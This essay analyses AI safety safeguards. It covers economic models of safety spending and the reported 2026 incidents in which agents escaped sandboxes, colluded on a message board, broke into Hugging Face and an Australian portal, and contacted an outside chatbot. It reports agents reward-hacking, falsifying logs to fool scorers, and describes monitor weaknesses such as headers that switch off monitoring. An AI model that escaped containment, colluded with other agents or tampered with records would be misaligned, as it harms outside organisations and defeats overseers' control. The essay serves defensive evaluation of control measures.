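When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. If two developers respond to a lower price by doubling their spending on both safety and performance, each one's odds of a safe outcome fall by 16%. If each started with a 90% chance of a safe outcome, the chance that neither causes a disaster drops from 81% to 78%, so a growing safety budget doesn't prove that safeguards are keeping up.

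Jensen and colleagues also find that one developer can become very safe if a subsidy puts it so far ahead that the others can't compete, because it can then slow down. Smaller subsidies can make things worse. They checked these results by computing many examples but did not prove them. Each developer in their model makes only one choice, so the model shows the direction of the incentives but not how safeguards change from year to year. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have since built another model of AI firms in a race, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a broadly similar conclusion.

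### When safety gets cheaper

A developer whose classifiers become as cheap to run as Anthropic's has much less reason to remove them. But the developer can also use the improvement to run a more dangerous model at the same level of risk, so making safeguards cheaper doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Robert Trager and colleagues to explain how competition can cancel out safety improvements. If researchers found a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and every company adopted it, the systems on the market a few years later could be just as risky as before, because each company would have used the extra safety to try to outperform its rivals. But a company that already pushes performance as far as it can has nothing to gain by taking more risk, so safer technology makes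 it safer. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at companies that care least about safety. Under some assumptions, a safety improvement in the model even raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers those assumptions restrictive and very unlikely to hold in practice.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can happen without any competitors. A single developer chooses a level of capability C, and other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The outcome is worth C + k to the developer if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one, where k is how much more the developer values life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is less than k.

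The results for k = 1 are below, assuming that capability can't usefully go above 3:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer then builds something it would otherwise have left alone. Once the developer has no use for more capability, further safety work only reduces the risk. The essay compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. After planes became safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer.

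How far this applies to AI depends on whether developers are holding back. One reader of the essay objected that they aren't, so safety work has little restraint to loosen. The essay's author mostly agreed, but expected developers to hold back more as AI systems become more dangerous. OpenAI now acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases, which suggests that this has begun.

All of these models also assume that developers weigh safety against performance consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that developers don't necessarily choose the safety measures that give the most protection for the cost. A company might keep an expensive safeguard because customers have heard of it and drop a cheap one because no team wants to maintain it.

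### When removing a safeguard is justified

One good argument against treating every cut as erosion is that accidents cost money too. In the earlier example, a company that expects an accident to cost it more than about $11 million should keep the $1 million layer out of self-interest. This argument is strongest when the company pays for all the damage, and weaker when most of the harm falls on other people or the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

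Another argument is that some safeguards make the product better. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the safety tax θ can be zero or negative, and their example is the self-driving car, which few people will buy unless it is safe. Similarly, a sandbox can spare a programmer from approving every command. But some features of the same product can have a positive safety tax. Jensen and colleagues expect one when a carmaker extends self-driving from highways to city streets.

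The best argument for removing a layer is that some layers prevent very few accidents. In the earlier illustration, 5% of harmful acts are hard for every layer to catch. With 100 dangerous events a year, dropping the fourth layer raises the expected number of accidents only from 3.3 to 3.7 a year. If the company uses the savings to lower the other three layers' miss rate on hard acts from 90% to 80%, the expected number falls to 2.6, which is below the 3.3 expected with the original four layers.

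To tell erosion from justified removal, a company therefore has to know how many harmful acts the layer would stop that the others miss. An accident-free record doesn't show this, because it would probably look the same whether or not the layer was needed. The company also has to test the layer alongside the others as they currently run. At Bhopal, a scrubber and a flare tower were supposed to back up the refrigeration unit, but neither was ready to do so when the gas leaked.

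Whether a safety cut is justified also depends on whether the danger has gone down. Switching off the refrigeration would have been reasonable if the tank had been empty. NASA cut its safety staff while it was flying more often, which increased the need for them. If the danger is still there, the savings have to be greater than the expected harm, including harm to people outside the company.

It helps to ask whether the company would still remove the safeguard if it cost nothing to run. If so, the company presumably has another reason, such as the safeguard blocking useful work or interfering with another layer. If not, the company is removing it to save money. That can be legitimate, but the company needs evidence about what it is giving up before it decides.

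Anthropic's tests of its cheaper classifiers against the older ones come fairly close to meeting this standard. Proving that a layer is unnecessary is harder. If the layer stops none of 300 harmful acts that the other layers missed, a tester can be 95% confident that it would stop fewer than 1% of such acts. But if there are three other layers, and each independently fails 10% of the time, the tester needs about 300,000 harmful test acts to collect 300 that all three miss.

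## Have AI companies weakened or strengthened their safeguards since 2025?

AI companies have done both. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some of their written safety commitments, and both now say they may do less depending on what competitors do. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both have tightened how they train and test models, and have stopped some work to do so. Competition is a well-documented reason for the looser commitments. Cost may help explain the gaps in safeguards that allowed the break-in, but OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason.

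### Looser commitments

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to test new models for dangers, down from months. Unnamed people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that the company was under pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since an automated test can try more prompts in an hour than a person can in a month, but some dangers are found only when a skilled tester has time to follow up an odd result.

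A few days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they require. One clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

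The argument for the clause is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, withholding it mainly inconveniences honest customers. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower everyone's standard, because each company could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest competitor's and still follow its own policy. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to weaken safeguards in response to competition, but that isn't evidence that it has done so. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but the announcement didn't mention the clause.

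Anthropic made the larger change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make its safeguards adequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

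Anthropic's defense is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, especially when rivals are close behind and have worse safeguards. It is weaker as a general rule, because every leading company can say the same about the others, and then nobody pauses. A pledge to pause can also be useful before anyone has to act on it, because a company that expects to stop if its safeguards aren't ready has a reason to finish them early.

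The change is the best-documented case of competition weakening a commitment, because the company itself cites competition as a reason. It doesn't show that the safeguards on any Claude model became weaker in February.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed public account of several AI safeguards failing together concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents broke into the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 without anyone telling them to. They ran code on 41 of the worker machines that process datasets, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

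OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of its tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of their sandbox.

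METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. They mainly aimed to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

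State of each safeguard during the test, and what OpenAI found afterwards:

| Safeguard | During the test | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Present, but it failed | Training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Switched off on purpose | They would have flagged the agents' work |
| Instructions and agent software used in products | Not used | They can cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold |
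| Automatic review of risky actions | Not used | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI rechecked |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Not running on these tests | The monitors in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Sandbox and network rules | Running, but agents got past them | A shared service had unknown flaws |
| Security alerts and staff response | Running, but staff underestimated the problem | Some early signs should have led to a faster response |

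OpenAI had a good technical reason for switching off the classifiers. It wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength to decide what protection the public versions would need. The test consists of attacking software, so a classifier that blocks cyberattacks would have blocked the test. OpenAI's finding that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work is less impressive than it sounds, because they would presumably also have flagged agents that stuck to the assigned task.

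The reason is less convincing for the automatic review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. In principle, a reviewer could let an agent attack its assigned target and block attacks on anything else. The instructions OpenAI gives agents in its products might also have kept the agents from attacking other targets, though perhaps they would have made the measurement less reliable. OpenAI calls its experiments with both safeguards preliminary, and it designed the test of the instructions after the incident.

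A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm doesn't change what the agent can do. OpenAI could therefore have monitored its test of hacking ability, which ran with the classifiers off, without limiting the agent. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it judged riskiest, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) doesn't explain why that judgment left out this test. Monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the compute of the work it covers, so cost may have played a part, though OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI may simply have trusted the sandbox.

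The claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning also needs some care, because it refers to the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, not the one it had in July. For its reviews of past activity, the company had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already received one in June and let the test continue.

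The sandbox failed in stages. On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. When the second tried to connect to the internet, the network rules blocked it. It then got out through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages and had internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but nobody knew about the flaws in this service. The company says its controls had "balanced security and utility", because some tasks required browsing or extra software. This is the closest OpenAI comes to documenting a trade-off behind the break-in, and it concerns usefulness rather than money.

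The package service was also a shared point of failure for two barriers, the one between the agents and the one around them. Many research jobs used it, so agents with no other connection could send messages through it, and they could also use it to reach the internet. OpenAI now uses nested boundaries, which are meant to prevent a single compromised service from being enough to let agents out.

### How the sandbox's failure affected training

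The sandbox's flaws may also have weakened the model's **alignment training**. Agents in training had been leaving notes for each other in the package service since May, and some had used it to reach the internet. During this period, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat and increasingly shared data with each other without permission.

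Some of this behavior earned rewards during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Training then made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI tries to fix tasks that can reward cheating, but says it can't catch every flaw at the scale of its training.

Although a sandbox and a model's training work on different principles, a leak in the sandbox may have helped to undermine the training. Agents could have learned in training that looking for a way out is sometimes rewarded, then acted on that when they were stuck on a test two months later. OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to what happened in July. This is still the clearest known way for a technical barrier and a trained disposition to fail together in an AI system.

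Training didn't fail completely. A small minority of agents recognized the attack as unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% of them joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it had no permission to attack another company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

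### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The team also saw an agent using the message board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason. A hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert easy to dismiss.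 Staff may also have wanted to avoid losing the results, but the published record contains no evidence of this.

The agents' heavy use broke the service on 4 July. This time staff found signs of the administrator-level intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The people leading the response didn't realize how much the agents had been communicating, although the internal team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had used another flaw to get back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

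OpenAI was also slow to recognize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted a separate investigation. The two companies established that they were investigating the same attack only after staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. OpenAI began to stop the runs nearly 12 days after the agents first connected to the internet following the restart.

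The response failed partly because different people held different pieces of information, much as Rasmussen described in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules cost little compared with monitoring every agent, so it is harder to blame the old arrangement on expense.

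### How far to trust the account

Most of what the public knows about the safeguards comes from OpenAI. METR sent two of its own researchers and one from Redwood Research to the company's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could report on the agents' behavior, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the review did not independently confirm that the missing layers would have worked.

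OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also says it knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The review also had a problem with independence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in six days, so they analyzed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once left out that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would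 have noticed. They thought they couldn't have done a comparable investigation in the time without AI help.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the scorer, and OpenAI's and METR's accounts of these attempts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but neither organization explains the discrepancy. A monitor is much less useful if an agent can edit the record the monitor reads. METR did find that an agent had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so a monitor that read the whole record could have noticed them.

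### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI first responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It blocked ExploitGym and removed the package service from the environment where agents ran their code. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with the models derived from it.

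On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI attributed its August pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the Preparedness Framework. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models.

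OpenAI has expanded its monitoring to cover tests of its strongest models with tools, including tests like those in July, which the earlier monitoring missed. The company also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment.

The total cost of the pause is not public. The two-week stop took up about 4% of a year, but many projects were stopped for longer. In mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment research first, but the pause had presumably delayed some of that research too. A broad stop can therefore delay the work that would make it unnecessary. OpenAI also gave up the research model and lost some of the benefit of the compute used to train it.

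Altman said at the time that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". The pause is better evidence that OpenAI holds this priority than a written policy would be, because the company had to give something up. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without a public scandal, or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### The network incident in September

The strengthened safeguards faced their first serious test on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a supposedly offline training run reached an outside chatbot. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using stored copies of web pages. When its searches found nothing useful, it began testing the limits of its network access.

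NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that a filter blocked the agent's first direct attempt to contact the chatbot. The agent then found another route and, after one trial question, sent the chatbot 18 requests for help with its task. The monitors flagged this within about 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed and staff had to shut it down by hand.

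OpenAI responded much faster than in July, when it took nearly 12 days to begin stopping the runs. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since one agent asking a chatbot for help is easier to deal with than hundreds attacking another company. But the incident shows that the monitoring OpenAI had added could catch an escape that the network controls had missed. Detection had improved enough that the weak point was now stopping the problem once it was noticed.

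OpenAI had justified the training run with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held for this agent but not in general. According to the Romanian Mediafax report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had got out by a similar route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

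Part of the problem was how OpenAI interpreted the alerts. Even when an agent's requests had reached services outside the sandbox, OpenAI sometimes concluded that its attempt to get out had failed because it hadn't obtained the information it was looking for. This easy mistake would have hidden the cases in which the network barrier had failed but the agent had gained nothing from it.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September, although reports at the time also mentioned other incidents. The pause lasted about 11 days. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that the gap was closed and doing further testing with simulated attacks. It added two independent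 blocks, each of which should be enough to prevent the same escape, and limited the addresses that agents could look up.

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), an India.com report, adds that OpenAI won't resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalized its behavior. This is stricter than fixing the network and resuming training. The model is also the second that OpenAI has abandoned in about two months. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that cost or haste caused the network gap.

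Better monitoring also uncovers old failures. On 11 August, while reviewing past activity, OpenAI discovered that an agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. The agent had been looking for figures on public spending on medicines and had opened some private files. Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the incident after 54 days and told the Australian government 30 days later. The company has since notified dozens of organizations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expects the review to take months.

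A rise in disclosed incidents is poor evidence that safeguards are weakening, because it can also mean that a company has started looking for incidents. The Australian case happened before the summer's changes, and OpenAI might never have found it without them.

### Withheld releases and Anthropic's pauses

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The decision didn't depend on an attack or an escape by that model, which is how testing before release should work. But it came eight days after the network incident, while the company was under intense scrutiny, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

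Shelving a model also has different costs from a pause. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up the income from selling it, at least for a time, while competitors could keep releasing theirs. The company hasn't published an estimate of the cost, and outsiders can't easily make one, because customers who would have used the new model may keep using the old one.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. On 31 August it announced that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also reportedly delayed pretraining by six weeks, which would be longer than either of OpenAI's two pauses. However, the three covered different work, and delaying a run before it starts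 wastes less than stopping it halfway.

Anthropic stopped some work about six months after it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so a company may pause even when its policy doesn't require it. The old pledge, however, would have applied as soon as safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities, before any accident, whereas most of the pauses in 2026 came after agents had broken into someone else's systems.

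## How can layers be kept independent in practice?

In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used one package service both to send each other messages and to reach the internet, so two barriers failed together. Chemical engineers use a rule to help find shared weaknesses like this before an accident. Several of OpenAI's changes since July remove shared weaknesses of this kind.

### The rule for an independent protection layer

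Many chemical companies use a method called layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in 2001. Analysts describe one possible accident, including what starts it, and list the safeguards that could stop it. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it meets three conditions. It must work whatever started the accident and whichever other layer has failed. It must be effective, meaning it can stop the accident by itself and in time. It must be auditable, meaning people can use tests and records to check that it works as claimed.

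Suppose a tank overflows because its level sensor sticks. An alarm that reads the same sensor doesn't count as an independent layer, because it would stay silent. An alarm with its own sensor can count, but only together with an operator who has time to close the valve. Analysts can usually divide the expected number of accidents by at least ten for a layer that qualifies, but they make no reduction for one that doesn't.

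This rule is stricter than necessary for deciding which layers to keep. In the earlier illustration with hard cases, the second layer missed 44% of the acts that got past the first, so it still stopped more than half of them. The rule is useful because it keeps a company from assuming a miss rate of 10% when the real one is 44%.

### Checking one AI monitor against the rule

One example of a safeguard layer is the reviewing model in OpenAI's four-stage monitor. In a hypothetical accident, an agent in training leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's systems because its alignment training has failed.

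The reviewer is only partly independent of that cause. It reads the agent's chain of thought, which training can make less revealing, and its tool use, which is harder to disguise because an agent can't break into a server without sending commands. Diario TI reports that the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps the reviewer understand the task, but a document that misled the agent could mislead the reviewer too. OpenAI's best-performing monitors were also built on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which took part in the July attack.

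The reviewer may also depend on the sandbox. According to Diario TI, the agents in July gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with that access could withhold or alter what a monitor reads, if the records pass through the machines it controls. METR and Redwood Research found a simpler dependence in the version of the monitor OpenAI used until 21 July. Two headers, settings that a user's software attaches to a request, could switch off monitoring for new agents. An agent able to set them could have decided whether it was monitored. The testers advised OpenAI to isolate the monitor better from the agents and to check that it is running.

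The reviewer can count as a layer against some accidents but not others. It can't stop anything by itself, so, like the tank alarm, it counts only together with a response. After the September alert, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failed automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Two and a half hours would be fast enough to stop a break-in that takes more than a day, but much too slow to stop the theft of a small file.

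The reviewer does worst on the third condition. OpenAI publishes no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer misses fewer than one harmful act in ten. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. At 75% coverage, even a perfect monitor would miss a quarter of harmful acts if they were spread evenly over the traffic. On the public evidence, a chemical engineer would not credit the reviewer with a tenfold reduction in risk.

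### Keeping the monitor out of training

The chain of thought is less useful to a monitor if it also affects the model's reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehavior and led models to hide their intent.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidance, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, aims to keep the monitoring of a model's reasoning separate from the training reward. According to The Indian Express, it recommends that automated graders, which help set the reward, not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. They can still penalize cheating visible in the model's actions or finished work. Monitors do read the reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't change the reward when they flag something.

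Graders that don't see an agent's reasoning will reward some cheating that only the reasoning would reveal. Suppose an agent finds the answer to a math problem in a leaked file and then writes a plausible derivation. A grader that sees only the derivation will give it full marks. The developer accepts this so that a monitor has a better chance of noticing the cheating.

Graders and monitors still both examine the agent's actions, so a model that learns to disguise its actions from a grader may also get past a monitor. Developers who discard models that set off many alarms may also end up choosing models that are better at hiding. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty in training, because a developer chooses between a few models while training adjusts each one many times.

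Separation also can't guarantee that a model's written reasoning stays informative, since a more capable model may do more of its thinking without writing it down, even if nobody penalized it for what it wrote.

### Monitors that look at different things

A developer can also use monitors from different model families, but the evidence so far suggests that this helps less than one might hope, because capable models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Giving the monitors different information may help more.

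*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a gap that a second activation probe might not close. Deception probes are meant to detect conflict between a model's true and stated goals, but a model that believes its harmful behavior is right has no such conflict. Haralambiev trained two models on a simple task with the same reinforcement learning procedure. One, "the Liar", gave openly hostile answers, while the other learned to be misaligned in a consistent way. Probes could detect only the Liar.

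Haralambiev also proves that if a model's beliefs are complex enough, no probe that runs in a practical amount of time can do meaningfully better than guessing. The proof involves triggers that resemble pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from chance. It shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

A network log doesn't have this problem, because it records an upload to an unknown server regardless of how the model classifies it. But it can miss a theft over a permitted connection, as in the attack on Cowork. A monitor that reads the agent's commands might flag those commands as suspicious. The two checks should therefore have different hard cases, which Littlewood and Miller's model requires for independence.

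OpenAI's monitor already uses several kinds of information, but its stages are less independent than they could be because they form a cascade. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has separate investigating agents for security and alignment. The security agents look for incidents that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment agents look for behavior worth studying. Both investigate only what the reviewing model has flagged, so neither can catch what that model misses.

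Teams can also train their monitors on different examples. If two teams use the same collection of attacks, both monitors may miss the kinds it leaves out. Dividing the examples between the teams avoids this, but the monitors may still share a written definition of harm. If that definition doesn't mention agents leaving each other notes, both monitors might miss a message board.

### Stopping a job from outside

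A stop command inside a research job works only if the job's own software carries it out. Raj reports that OpenAI considers research jobs unsuitable for critical protections because they run frequently changing code from many teams. Control Room, the company's central off switch, therefore acts on the inference engines, the software that runs the models, which have fewer and more uniform code paths. An agent that has taken over its own machine might be able to delete a shutdown command there, but it still needs Control Room's permission to produce its next output.

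The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor can order a stop directly. If that had worked in September and the monitor had judged the alert serious enough, the run could have ended within about 16 minutes of the escape.

Under the chemical industry's rule, a monitor and Control Room would normally count as one layer because neither can stop an escape without the other. If the monitor misses an escape, Control Room does nothing unless a person notices the problem and gives the order.

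Control Room also can't undo what has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a job may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent launched earlier could in principle finish uploading a file. The 35-second delay comes from caching, in which the engines reuse a recent permission instead of requesting a new one each time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A model running outside the approved software wouldn't request permission, so OpenAI continually checks for such models, according to The Insider.

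One central service creates a new common cause of failure, but OpenAI has made it fail in the safer direction. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests. An outage therefore delays research instead of removing the off switch. The Insider reported in November that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often Control Room has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

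### Records an agent can't change

Monitors and investigators need a reliable record of what an agent did. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after the July break-in. OpenAI's September guidance recommends write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit them afterwards. This also prevents staff from changing a record by accident. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the storage should cover agents' transcripts from reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use.

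Write-once storage protects a record from an agent that gains access to it later, but an agent that controls the software writing the entries can still write false ones. The developer therefore has to create the record somewhere the agent has no control. The inference engine can record every word the model produces, and a network gateway can record every connection that passes through it. If the gateway recorded an upload that doesn't appear in the transcript, an investigator would know something was wrong.

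Two logs can still share a weakness, such as an administrator account that can switch both off. Permanent storage also makes it harder to delete private information from transcripts, which would matter more for customers' conversations than for training runs.

### Network barriers without a shared weak point

OpenAI said in August that it had designed its new network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when not in use. For example, a package service can get its software from a separate machine that has internet access but takes no commands from agents. An agent that takes over the package service would then still have to break into that machine to reach the internet.

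The September guidance also recommends that developers look for gaps by using partly trained versions of their frontier models to attack the sandbox and its surrounding network, after checking that this is safe. It recommends testing every service a model could access during training, such as a store of saved web pages. The package service in July was a gap of this kind.

The escape on 20 September came about a month after OpenAI announced its new network design. Business Today attributes the escape to a DNS misconfiguration, so the agent didn't need to take over a service first. Barriers designed to survive one break-in can still depend on the same setting. OpenAI has since added two blocks, which also need protection from a shared mistake if they are to be independent. For instance, they could have separate configuration files that different people review.

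### Testing whether the layers are independent

**Switching off one layer at a time** shows how much the layer adds to the others. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 harmful acts against two monitors and a network barrier. Each monitor misses 10% of the acts, and the barrier misses 1%, independently of the monitors. If the monitors are similar, they both miss 9% of all acts. If they are independent, they both miss 1%. (These figures are invented.)

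| Switched off | Acts that get through if the monitors are similar | Acts that get through if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1 |
| Monitor A | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor B | 10 | 10 |
| Both monitors | 100 | 100 |
| Network barrier | 900 | 100 |

Switching off one of two monitors lets ten times as many harmful acts through if the monitors are independent, but makes almost no difference if they are similar. A manager looking for savings could test the removal of each similar monitor separately and conclude that the developer needs neither, but removing both would let 100 harmful acts through instead of 9. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests whenever it removes a layer.

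Switching off a layer can be dangerous. OpenAI describes the models in the July incident as "operating under reduced safeguards", and the sandbox the company was relying on then failed. Monitors are easier to test safely, because the developer can leave them all running and ignore one monitor's verdicts when counting the results. The developer can test a network barrier by giving the agent a fake target inside a closed network.

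**Testing a layer on what another missed** measures the conditional failure rate directly. OpenAI's random 5% sample does something like this for its probes, but it reveals only the misses that the reviewing model catches. To find acts that both miss, testers have to plant harmful acts and keep a list of them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts as well as recorded incidents. Planted acts can be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so testers need to check the results against real incidents as they turn up.

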